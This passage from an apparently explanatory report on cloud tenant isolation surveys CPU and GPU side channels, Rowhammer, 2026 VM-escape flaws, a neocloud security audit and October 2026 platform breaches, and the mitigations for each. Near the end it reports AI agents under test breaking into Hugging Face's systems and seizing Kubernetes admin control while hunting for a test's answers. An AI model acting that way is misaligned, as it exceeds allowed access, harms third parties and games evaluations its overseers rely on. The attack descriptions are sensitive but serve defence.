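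Kaspersky gives the leak rate as 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors, with almost perfect reliability. That is about 30 times as fast as L1TF Reloaded. However, the host usually runs a separate copy of QEMU for each virtual machine, so an attacker who reads the memory of their own copy doesn't automatically get the clinic's data. That copy may still hold host secrets, such as keys for encrypted disks. If those keys also protect other customers' disks, the damage could spread to those customers.

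SecurityWeek's *VMScape* described the attack as affecting all AMD Zen processors and older Intel ones. The Linux kernel documentation has a longer list, which includes Intel's Skylake and Cascade Lake generations, many processors from Alder Lake onwards, and Hygon processors, which are based on AMD's design.

Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest runs and before the host returns to a program such as QEMU. The predictor then takes time to retrain, but the host can skip the clearing when the kernel handles a guest's request by itself. Intel says its existing protections are sufficient when Linux applies them this way.

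### New leaks in 2026

The clearest new leak between customers in 2026 was on Cloudflare Workers, a serverless platform that can run many customers' programs in a single process. Researchers used Spectre to steal a login token from another Worker at up to 12 bits per second, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026). A website accepts such a token as proof of a user's identity. At the top speed, stealing a 200-character token would take a little over two minutes, so even a leak this slow can be enough to take over an account. Cloudflare says it has blocked the attack.

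Other discoveries that year crossed boundaries inside one system, and nobody has shown that they work between virtual machines of different customers:

| Attack or flaws | Affected processors | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt Injection, August | Intel and AMD | Kernel memory, to an ordinary user on the same system |
| Branch Target Reuse, September | Intel, AMD and Arm | Data from browsers, language runtimes and kernels that compile code as they run |
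| Three flaws announced by Google Cloud, November | AMD Turin | One process's data to another inside a virtual machine |

Interrupt Injection bypassed all current defences against Spectre attacks that mislead the branch predictor. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reported that it read kernel memory with about 92% accuracy in the researchers' test. This could matter for platforms that run different customers' containers on one kernel, since kernel memory may hold data from all of them. Giving each customer a separate kernel would limit what the attack could reach.

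*New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on Branch Target Reuse, which targets compilers that produce machine code while a program runs. Many web and serverless platforms use these compilers. For the AMD Turin flaws, customers have to update their own operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines, according to *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026). A provider's updates alone would therefore leave the clinic exposed to a malicious plug-in on its own machine.

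Ordinary software bugs, like processor flaws, can expose a host's memory. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported that researchers used one to read 127 gigabytes of host memory at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

### Changing memory with Rowhammer

Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it many times per second. Repeatedly reading the same rows of memory disturbs the rows next to them, and a cell there may lose its charge before the next refresh, which flips its bit. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a tenant change another tenant's data without having access to it. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

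The attacker can't freely choose which bit to flip. They first have to find a weak cell in their own memory and then get the victim's data stored there. L1TF can help with the search because it can reveal where the attacker's own pages are in physical memory.

An attacker can use page merging to aim Rowhammer at another tenant's memory. *Flip Feng Shui* (Razavi, Gras and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who placed a copy of one of the victim's pages over a memory cell that Rowhammer could flip. The host merged the two pages and kept the attacker's copy. Rowhammer then changed the page without writing to it, so the host didn't make the usual private copy. In one demonstration, the attacker flipped a bit in a public key that the victim's virtual machine used to check logins. This weakened the key enough for the attacker to calculate a matching private key and log in. Providers that have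 stopped merging pages between customers have also blocked this method.

Servers usually have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. A common kind can correct one wrong bit in each group of 64 and detect two. It stops many Rowhammer attacks, but a detected error that it can't correct may crash the machine, which would take the clinic's website down. Three or more flips in one group may go unnoticed. *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocaru, Razavi and colleagues, 2019) showed that attackers could cause such unnoticed flips on older servers. Correcting an error takes measurable time, so an attacker can find weak bits one by one and then flip several together.

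Newer memory is still vulnerable. *Phoenix* (2025), by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, caused bit flips in all 15 of the DDR5 modules it tested, all made by SK Hynix. An ordinary program could gain full control of a desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. DDR5 chips correct some errors internally, but this did not prevent the attack. Refreshing the memory three times as often did, but it slowed the computer by about 8%. The tests used desktop modules, so they don't show how well servers with additional error correction would resist the attack.

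### Rowhammer on GPUs

GPUs have the same weakness, but their memory works differently enough that attackers needed new methods. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar caused eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a GPU for workstations and servers. In their threat model, the attacker and the victim take turns using one GPU, and the attacker wants to damage the victim's AI model.

A single bit flip can ruin a model because of how computers store its weights. In a common 16-bit format, some of the bits form an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. That one weight can then dominate the rest of the calculation. In the experiments, one flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. A clinic using such a model to sort X-rays would probably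 notice the drop, but a less damaging flip could be harder to spot.

Error correction would have fixed the bit flips in this experiment. It is optional on the A6000, and turning it on made AI models up to 10% slower and used about 6% of the memory. Tests on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, produced no flips, but that doesn't prove the A100 is immune to other ways of hammering.

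*GPUBreach* (2026), also from the University of Toronto, went further than damaging data. It used bit flips to alter the tables that decide which GPU memory each program can use, so an attacker's program could read and change other programs' data on the GPU. By combining this with bugs in Nvidia's driver, the researchers also took control of the computer that the GPU was attached to. Error correction makes such an attack much harder, but as on ordinary servers, several flips in one group can get past it. How far an attacker could get in a cloud also depends on whether the provider lets customers share a GPU and how it divides the memory between them.

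## How well are tenants separated on a shared GPU?

Suppose the clinic also runs a language model that drafts letters to patients. The model would leave a data-centre GPU idle most of the day, so the clinic rents part of one. What other tenants can learn depends largely on how the provider divides the GPU, because tenants share different parts of it under each method.

### What tenants share under each method

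By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns, and each has the whole processor during its time slice. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim et al., 2026) points out that this wastes capacity when a program needs only a fraction of the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead runs several programs at once under one server process.

A virtual GPU appears to a virtual machine as its own GPU. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, explain that a manager program in the hypervisor gives each virtual machine a fixed part of the GPU's memory. The virtual machines still take turns on the GPU's processor, in slices of milliseconds. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud all rent out virtual machines with virtual GPUs.

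Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with its A100 GPU in 2020, divides the hardware into up to seven partitions that run at the same time. Each has its own compute units, memory controllers and portion of the level 2 cache. A customer who doesn't want to share can rent a whole GPU.

The table compares these options. "Translations" means the cache of recently used address translations, which the GPU keeps so it doesn't have to look up a page's location on every access.

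| Method | Compute units | Caches | GPU memory | Translations | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Used in turns | Shared | Same chips | Shared | Shared |
| MPS | Used at the same time | Shared | Same chips | Shared | Shared |
| Virtual GPU | Used in turns | Shared | Fixed part each | Shared | One per virtual machine, with a shared manager on the host |
| MIG | Separate | Level 2 divided | Separate channels | Last level shared on the A100 generation | Shared between containers |
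| Whole GPU | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared between containers |

### Identifying a workload or recovering its data

Most published attacks between GPU tenants are fingerprinting attacks. The attacker records timings while known programs run, trains a classifier on the recordings, and uses it to guess which program a victim is running. Correctly identifying one of 20 equally likely language models gives the attacker about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20). That may help the attacker choose a further attack, but it doesn't reveal anything the victim wrote, such as a clinic's notes about a patient. The classifier also normally has to pick a program it was trained on, even if the victim is running something else.

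Data recovery means obtaining the prompts, replies or model weights themselves. Some results fall in between. The length of a reply, for example, reveals something about the victim's data and may hint at the kind of task, but it doesn't identify the reply, because many replies have the same length.

### Memory that nobody cleared

The simplest way to recover another program's data is to read what it left in memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) demonstrated this on GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Each compute unit has a small, fast local memory that programs use as scratch space. These GPUs did not clear it between programs, so an attacker could run a program that copied the previous program's data.

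On one AMD graphics card, about 181 megabytes leaked for each query to a language model with seven billion weights. The attacker could pick out the numbers entering the model's last layer and, knowing which public model it was, calculate the words of the reply without taking any timing measurements.

Apple fixed the LeftoverLocals flaw in its M3 and A17 processors, while Qualcomm and Imagination released software fixes for some products. AMD offered a mode that clears local memory between programs, but administrators had to turn it on. NVIDIA said its GPUs were not affected. MIG would also keep tenants out of each other's local memory. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) lists LeftoverLocals among the attacks that don't work between partitions.

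### Watching a neighbour take turns

Clearing memory doesn't hide how long a neighbour uses the GPU. Kim and colleagues ran an empty loop just long enough to continue into the attacker's next time slice. The loop's total running time therefore included the victim's slice in between, whose length varied with the victim's workload.

The researchers used a series of such measurements to identify which of 20 neural networks a victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect. They also identified which of 200 websites a victim's browser was displaying about 92% of the time, or 94% with MPS turned on. Other programs can interfere with the measurements, and the F1 score for neural networks fell as low as 50% when the number of background programs varied widely.

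Jin and colleagues obtained similar results between virtual machines by using Prime+Probe on the translation cache. The attacker primes the cache in one time slice and probes it in a later one. On a server set up like Azure's, with an NVIDIA A10 GPU, they identified 100 websites with 91% accuracy. They trained the classifier on one virtual machine and tested it on another, as a real attacker would have to.

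In another test, Jin and colleagues used small changes in the cache to find where an opponent was hiding in the game Counter-Strike 2. The attack required no list of known programs, but the attacker had to move a character past each suspected hiding place and compare measurements. NVIDIA decided the leak was not a bug, though it said newer GPUs would separate translations better.

### Leaks between MIG partitions

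MIG blocks ordinary Prime+Probe attacks on the level 2 cache because each partition has its own part of the cache. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on an H100, the generation after the A100. They found one exception. When a GPU program exits, the GPU empties the level 2 cache in every partition, but this happens too rarely to be of much use to an attacker.

The first version of MIG did not divide the last level of the translation cache between partitions. Zhang, Allen and colleagues exploited this in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023). The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes the result as a covert channel between partitions. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker could also identify image-recognition models this way, but only while the victim was loading them. NVIDIA says it closed this channel in the H100 generation.

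Gu and colleagues then found a different channel on the H100. A language model runs on the GPU as a long series of small jobs called kernels, which are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, started about 19,000 of them. Each start triggers memory barriers, instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. The barriers take effect in every partition's level 2 cache, so they slightly delay work in the other partitions too.

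The delay was only about 0.7% for the most useful type of read, but steady enough to measure. By timing many such reads in parallel, an attacker can see when the victim starts jobs. The attack identified 20 language models with an average F1 score of 94.3%.

The attacker could also tell how long GPT-Neo's replies were. A model processes the whole prompt at once in relatively long jobs, then produces the reply one token at a time in many short ones. The barriers become more frequent when the reply begins, and the length of this phase indicates how many tokens the reply contains. For replies of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker got the exact number 97.4% of the time.

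This works well only if the model handles one request at a time. With several requests in a batch, an attacker may see when replies end but cannot tell which reply belongs to which request. Gu and colleagues argue that customers rent partitions mainly for light use, where a batch of one is common. The clinic's letter-writing model is an example of such light use.

The attack also depends on the GPU. It also worked on the H200, but starting a job did not trigger barriers on the older A100 and A30. A victim can defend itself by adding random barriers as noise, but this slows its own memory operations. It can also combine its jobs into fewer, longer ones, but this takes a lot of programming. NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of a fix for the H100 generation, but said that stronger isolation in its newer Blackwell GPUs weakens the signal.

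### PAGE404 and the shared counters

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a Hopper GPU, from the same generation as the H100, with an Arm processor in one module. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, and if a program keeps reading the same page there, the system moves the page to the GPU's own memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that all MIG partitions share the counters that trigger these moves and the driver that carries them out.

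The GPU has 256 counters in eight sets of 32. Each counter tracks reads from a 2-megabyte stretch of memory. When a counter reaches 256, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the page that the program read last. If a program reads from too many stretches that belong to the same set, new counts displace old ones, as in a cache.

Two cooperating programs in different partitions can use this as a covert channel. To receive a bit, one program reads its own page almost 256 times and pauses. The sender either does nothing, for a 0, or reads enough other memory to displace the receiver's count, for a 1. The receiver then makes the remaining reads. If its page moves, the count survived and the bit is 0; otherwise, the bit is 1.

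The programs don't have their physical addresses, which determine the counter set. But they can request 512-megabyte pages, and the 256 stretches in such a page cover all 256 counters. The sender can therefore displace counts in all eight sets, including whichever one the receiver is using.

The driver provides another channel. It handles requests one at a time, so moving a page takes longer when another tenant keeps it busy.

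| | Shared counters | Shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| Covert channel speed | About 8,500 bits per second | About 8,100 bits per second |
| Error rate | 1.5% | 4% |
| Reliability | Rises to 15,500 bits per second with two sets, at about 5% error | Works in about half of runs |
| Fingerprinting | 10 GPU programs, about 94% | 20 language models, about 94% |

At 8,500 bits per second, a malicious program that already had a 2,048-bit key could send it to another partition in about a quarter of a second, with around 31 errors. As with any covert channel, that speed depends on the sender's cooperation. Fingerprinting through the counters required changing the victim programs to keep their data in the processor's memory.

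The fingerprints partly carried over to another provider. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a GH200 with different driver and software versions, rented from the company Lambda. The classifier was 72% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing among the 20 models.

The researchers also used driver delays to estimate the total number of tokens in a prompt and its reply, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, although they describe this as estimating prompt length. They tested 20 prompts, one at a time, on Google's small Gemma 3 1B model. The prompts were 8 to 18 tokens long and the replies 9 to 128, so nearly all the variation was in the replies. An error of 4.6 tokens would also be large for prompts that differed by at most 10. The experiment shows that an attacker can roughly estimate the total amount of text, but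 gives little evidence that an attacker can estimate prompt length alone.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It said the leaks were coarse and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, its fast connection between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attack works even when attacker and victim don't share NVLink, because the delays can come from the driver.

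The researchers are right about NVLink, since neither the counters nor the driver's queue depends on tenants sharing a link. NVIDIA calls the leaks coarse, which fits the attacks on uncooperative victims, since none of those attacks recovered any text. Whether the leaks are harmless depends on what NVIDIA promises, but a customer who expects a partition to hide which model they run doesn't get that protection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say an attacker could also use the counters to estimate, to within 5%, how many times a victim read a stretch of memory, which might support finer attacks.

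The researchers propose giving each partition its own counters and separating tenants' work in the driver. Virtual GPUs give each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support them on Arm systems such as the GH200. Separate drivers may not be enough, though. They cite MIGraine, an attack that uses page-fault delays and works between partitions even when each is a separate virtual GPU.

### Whole GPUs and the links between them

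A tenant who rents a whole GPU doesn't share its counters, caches or compute units, but the GPU may still be connected to others. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) demonstrated covert and side channels between GPUs joined by NVLink. The attacker used Prime+Probe on another GPU's level 2 cache, which requires permission to access that GPU's memory. A provider can block this attack by not giving tenants access to each other's GPUs.

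*NVBleed* (2025) exploits NVLink itself. NVIDIA let ordinary users read counters of NVLink traffic, which revealed information about other applications. An attacker can also look for delays caused by competing traffic, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues say this is becoming harder as links get faster. The link inside a GH200 carries 900 gigabytes per second, so filling it takes a lot of data.

GPUs with no direct link may still share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an attacker on one GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in that memory. The reads slowed down when a victim on another GPU wrote to main memory, because both GPUs depended on the same memory controller.

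The slowdown depended mostly on how many different pages the victim used. At 4 gigabytes per second, writing to a small area had little effect, but spreading the same traffic over a large area delayed the attacker's reads by a median of 80 nanoseconds, probably because the server has to look up more page addresses and those lookups also use main memory.

A covert channel built this way carried only 20 bits per second, but the leak from victims that were not cooperating with the attacker was more revealing. The attacker could rank a language model's replies by length with a correlation of 0.99. For models whose refusals are shorter than their answers, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy when refusals and answers were weighted equally. A refusal suggests that the user asked for something the model's rules forbid.

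The complete attack worked on about two thirds of newly started victim programs. It also required the model to keep sending data to main memory, which may happen when a model is too large for its GPU. The serving program vLLM with the caching tool LMCache, a common production setup, sent data in bursts and did not leak measurably. Providers can nearly eliminate the signal by putting tenants on GPUs that use different memory controllers, such as those on separate processors in the same server.

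### What expert routing reveals

With some language models, a neighbouring tenant can observe more than the length of a reply. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for instance, has 64 experts in a layer and selects six for each token depending on the text.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, first recorded the routing directly to find out what it revealed. They trained a classifier on the number of prompt tokens each expert handled to identify which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health record mentioned. The classifier was right 99.9% of the time when short prompts followed a known template and 56.5% when they were free text. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

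The routing of each new token revealed even more, allowing the attack to reconstruct over 90% of the tokens in the model's replies on three sets of questions. Many mistakes were near misses, such as "home" for "house", but one changed the year 1999 to 1989. Accuracy fell to 67.8% when an attack trained on medical text was used on general prompts.

They then tried to obtain the routing through side channels on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. Performance counters showed how many threads each expert used, which was almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens routed to it. To follow individual reply tokens, the attacker cleared the shared translation cache, waited for the model to produce a token, and timed reads from each expert's memory. The complete attacks identified 99.8% of illnesses in templated prompts and 82.5% of reply tokens.

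This is data recovery, but it requires much more access than the attacks on MIG because the attacker must read the GPU's performance counters and share the model's library with the victim. By default, Song and colleagues' test servers let only administrators use those counters. A tenant with a separate memory partition also wouldn't normally be able to access the clinic's copy of a model. MoEcho therefore provides stronger evidence that expert routing is sensitive than that another cloud tenant can observe it.

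### Hiding model weights in GPU memory

A company that trains its own model may worry more about someone copying the weights than about leaked reply lengths. The weights stay unchanged in GPU memory while the model runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that serving software usually stores them in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Someone who obtains a raw copy of the memory can use these patterns to find where each layer begins and rebuild the model.

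CloakLM is software that makes such a copy harder to use by shuffling weights within and between layers and scattering the underlying memory pages. The serving program keeps a map of the correct order, so it can still use the model. CloakLM also regulates traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server, which leaves an attacker less spare capacity for copying data out. Jain and colleagues report almost no slowdown on models from the Llama and Qwen families.

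The threat model covers three attackers: another tenant or server that can reach the memory over a network or through a modified driver, another GPU on the same connections, and someone with physical access. The victim's own operating system and drivers are trusted. Confidential GPUs address some of these threats by controlling access to the memory, but the weights inside it remain unencrypted.

Jain and colleagues describe the aim of CloakLM as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights remain readable, and the protection depends on the attacker not knowing how to put them back in order. It doesn't protect against anyone who can read the map between the program's addresses and physical memory. That could include an attacker who uses Rowhammer to alter the GPU's page tables, as in GPUBreach.

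## How often do tenants get through because of software flaws and misconfiguration?

A tenant who finds a flaw in the software that separates customers, or a setting the provider overlooked, may not need a timing attack. In 2026, researchers disclosed four flaws that let a virtual machine attack its Linux host, and testers showed that a tenant of one AI cloud provider could run commands on another tenant's systems. Nobody has measured how often this happens across the cloud. The evidence consists of disclosed flaws, tests by outsiders, and breaches that companies noticed.

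### Containers and the kernel they share

Containers share the host's kernel, so a tenant who can reach a flaw in the kernel's code for files, networking or memory may be able to take over the host. In a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, exploiting such a flaw only gives the tenant control of that virtual machine.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a flaw in the kernel code that splits large network packets. The code did not check a limit before writing to memory, so a user inside a container could become administrator of the host. SELinux, an extra set of access controls, did not prevent this, but the attacker needed permission to create network namespaces, which give a process its own view of the network. Red Hat released a fix for its newest system on 2 July, a day after publishing the bulletin.

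According to the security company Corgea (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August. So attackers had used it, though not necessarily to reach another cloud customer.

Replit, a platform for building software online, has rebuilt its system for running customers' projects around small virtual machines, each with its own Linux kernel. Abdulhussein (2026), in *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*, gives stronger isolation as one of the reasons.

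### Four escapes from virtual machines

Virtual machines still depend on the host's software. Three of the four escapes disclosed in 2026 exploited KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and the fourth exploited the host's networking code.

ITScape, a flaw in KVM, affects only hosts with 64-bit Arm processors. KVM imitates the hardware that delivers signals from devices to the processor and caches recent lookups. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* explains that KVM could release the same cache entry more than once when several operations cleared the cache at the same time, and then keep using memory it had already freed. The fix makes KVM release each entry exactly once. *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, an advisory from VirtFusion, which makes software for hosting companies, warns that a tenant with administrator rights in their own virtual machine could run code as administrator of the host. The vulnerability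 tracker OffSeq lists Linux 6.10, released in 2024, as affected.

Januscape and Zapscape involve tables that KVM builds from a guest's address tables on Intel and AMD processors. In Januscape, KVM could reuse a table that matched the address but served a different purpose. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* warns that this could crash the host or let a guest escape. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the fix adds one line that makes KVM compare the purpose as well as the address.

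In Zapscape, KVM checked that a table was valid and then freed some memory, which could make the table invalid. The fix frees the memory first and then checks the table. Red Hat's tracker entry, *Bug 2510891 (CVE-2026-64561)* (2026), traces the mistake to 2008 but attributes its serious harm to a change in 2020.

PwnEscape is a flaw in how the host handles network packets from a guest, not a flaw in KVM. A guest can leave the host to calculate a packet's checksum, a number that helps detect transmission errors, and tell it where in the packet to write the result. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) explains that the host didn't check this position against the packet's header, which contains the packet's destination. A malicious guest could therefore make the host overwrite a header it had already read and acted on.

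| | Disclosed | Age of the flaw | Shown in a laboratory | Shown on production systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | June | About 2 years | Guest ran code in the host's kernel | None reported |
| Januscape | July | 16 years | Guest crashed the host; some reports of a full escape | None reported |
| Zapscape | August | 18 years, seriously harmful for 6 | Full escape, on a processor imitated in software | None reported |
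| PwnEscape | October | About 18 years | Guest crashed the host and gained full control of it | Guest read host memory |

The PwnEscape leak worked on Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs customers' code in Firecracker virtual machines on servers rented from EC2. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that a guest could keep sending packets that each leaked about 32 bytes of host memory. The researcher crashed and took over only his own hosts, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that nobody in its testing programme had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data, and there were no reports of real attacks.

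Firecracker's small size did not help here, because the flaw was in the host kernel beneath it. Yibelo, who discovered the flaw, points out in *PwnEscape* that a guest also interacts with the host's emulated devices, virtual network, packet filters and memory management. A threat model for virtual machines therefore has to cover all of these. Vercel's covered some of them. In *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the company invited attacks on both the Firecracker virtual machine and the host's network firewall.

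### Scores, patches and the time between them

Red Hat rated ITScape and Zapscape 7 out of 10 for severity and described their main effect as instability or denial of service, although researchers had demonstrated full escapes with both. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* marks the Zapscape score as preliminary, and a user asked the company to reconsider it after the demonstration appeared. That demonstration was not ready for use against a cloud, but the researcher expected adapting it to be fairly simple. A provider that patches strictly in order of score could leave a working escape open longer than it intended.

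Attackers can also exploit a flaw before a patch is ready. The Januscape flaw became public on 6 July. Five days later, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) listed fixes as pending for all seven affected versions of Ubuntu, although code that could crash a host was already public. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known use of the flaw by attackers. In the meantime, providers could protect themselves by turning off nested virtualization, the feature that lets tenants run virtual machines inside their own.

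The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim (2026) announced the ITScape flaw on 10 June along with the kernel fix and recommended two related patches. Red Hat released its update for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 about three weeks later. AlmaLinux had patched kernels ready for testing the day after PwnEscape's disclosure, but the kernel's developers consider that fix incomplete. They say in the official description, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) reproduces, that the host shouldn't accept such packets in the first place and that a fuller check needs more work.

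The clinic cannot install any of these patches itself, because they belong in the host's kernel. It depends on the provider to act quickly.

### Testing 25 AI cloud providers

Some providers leave tenants exposed to flaws for which patches came out years ago. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report on tests of "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI. All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these companies. Between April and July 2026, 25 providers gave the firm 32 clusters for extensive testing.

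The testers started with an ordinary customer's access. They compared installed software with published minimum safe versions and checked whether the provider had configured the network and other shared systems properly. They also interviewed providers and customers. They looked only for publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old.

The most serious failure was at a provider that ran different tenants' containers on the same machines. It used vCluster, which gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes system, but ignored the vCluster developers' advice to also give tenants separate machines. The provider's software was at least two years out of date, and its network did not properly block traffic between tenants by default. Anyone on the internet could also reach the program that manages containers on each machine.

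Together, these mistakes gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run commands on its systems. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and demonstrated it between two of their own accounts. One of the other tenants sold access to language models. An attacker could have read its customers' prompts or altered the replies. Altered replies are especially dangerous if a coding agent runs commands that appear in them. The provider took a few months to fix the problems.

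The testers found several other kinds of failure:

| What was wrong | What the testers could reach |
|---|---|
| A monitoring system used one key for all tenants | Logs and measurements from every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency |
| A GPU network's default partition was still active | 532 machine names and network endpoints, some belonging to other customers |
| Another GPU network put tenants in the default partition | 80 machines, although the testers rented only four |
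| Several providers ran an outdated NVIDIA container tool | Administrator control of the system hosting the container |
| A network card trusted the tenant's server | A private link to the card's own processor |

The GPU networks used InfiniBand, a fast connection between servers. Partition keys determine which machines can see each other, and other keys stop a tenant from changing the network's settings. On the cluster where 80 machines were visible, the provider had not set the key that protects network devices' configuration. The provider said it had rushed to get the machines ready for the testers. The partitions were so badly configured that the testers' own four servers failed a basic test of the connections between them.

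Testers broke out of containers at several providers that were running an outdated NVIDIA tool with a flaw called NVIDIAScape, which became public in 2025. The "host" they reached was itself a virtual machine, and they did not try to break out of it. In these cases, the virtual machine limited the damage from the container's failure.

### Management networks and trusted network cards

A tenant may also gain control of a host through the systems providers use to manage their machines. A server usually has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely. Nanos and colleagues found management networks that tenants could reach, and saw information about other tenants there. A tenant who logged in to a neighbour's controller could take over that server without exploiting a hypervisor.

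NVIDIA's BlueField network card has its own processor, memory and copy of Linux, and providers often use it to keep tenants' networks separate. Its default settings treat the administrator of the server that contains it as trusted. That suits a company running its own servers, but a tenant who rents a whole machine is often its administrator, so the default settings can give trusted status to a tenant the card is meant to restrict.

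In an initial check of a handful of providers, the testers found at least one server with this link open. A tenant who used the link to tamper with the card could also affect whoever rented the machine next, because reinstalling the server's software leaves the card's software unchanged. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes the link. Renting a whole server protects the clinic from neighbours who share its processor, but not from changes a previous tenant made to the card.

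### How far the test results reach

Nanos and colleagues do not name the providers whose isolation failed, so customers can't use the report to avoid them. They also don't say how many of the 25 had each failure, so no published count supports the word "most" in the title. The sample was not random, and a cluster that a provider sets up for a reviewer may be better or worse than the ones its customers get. The testers also did not look for undiscovered flaws, so they probably missed some ways for tenants to get through.

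The results that name providers cover only software versions. Microsoft Azure passed the checks on its container software but ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum in both environments tested. An outdated driver is much weaker evidence of danger than a successful attack. The testers told every provider what they had found and, before publishing, either received written confirmation of a fix or verified it themselves.

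The report shows that several commercial providers had basic failures in 2026, and that one combination of them let a tenant take over another tenant's systems. It gives no industry-wide rate and little evidence of how well the largest clouds separate their customers.

### The break-ins of October 2026

At least nine AI developer platforms disclosed security incidents in October 2026. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), written for the cloud security company Wiz, collected the companies' notices and added three more incidents in early November. The table gives the causes companies had stated by the end of October.

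| Company | Date of disclosure | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Access to credentials |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Access to credentials |
| Lightning AI | 15 October | Access to credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | A legacy system |
| Railway | 20 October | Privilege escalation in its build systems |
| Warp | 23 October | A third-party supplier |

The other three were Andromeda, CommandCode and Northflank. Most of the investigations were still under way, so the companies may revise these explanations.

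Most of the stated causes involve an outsider breaking into the company, and none involves one tenant breaking through the barrier around another. Railway is harder to classify because build systems process customers' code, so an intruder might have started as a customer. Its preliminary explanation leaves this unclear. The result for customers may be much the same either way, because someone who controls a platform's management systems has host control and can take customers' secrets without attacking their containers one by one.

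The intruders mainly looked for stored passwords and keys, especially those that gave access to AI models. In one case that Wiz investigated, someone tested a stolen key within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Days later, they used it to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Zeabur is closing down because of its breach.

According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July through a shared service that processes uploaded datasets. The agents used malicious dataset descriptions to run code on the service's machines, then gained administrator control of several Kubernetes clusters. In the terms of this reference, they went from service access to host control. Hugging Face had no rule to stop containers from running with dangerous privileges. OpenAI said the agents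 were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### Why side-channel theft is rare in the record

Known incidents involve stolen credentials and software flaws far more often than side channels, perhaps partly because people notice them. Using a stolen AI key runs up a bill, and a crashed host takes down all its virtual machines. A neighbouring tenant who times a cache doesn't need to log in to the victim's system or change any files. L1TF Reloaded, for example, went unnoticed on both clouds where researchers tested it. An attacker who only reads memory through a software flaw might also go unnoticed.

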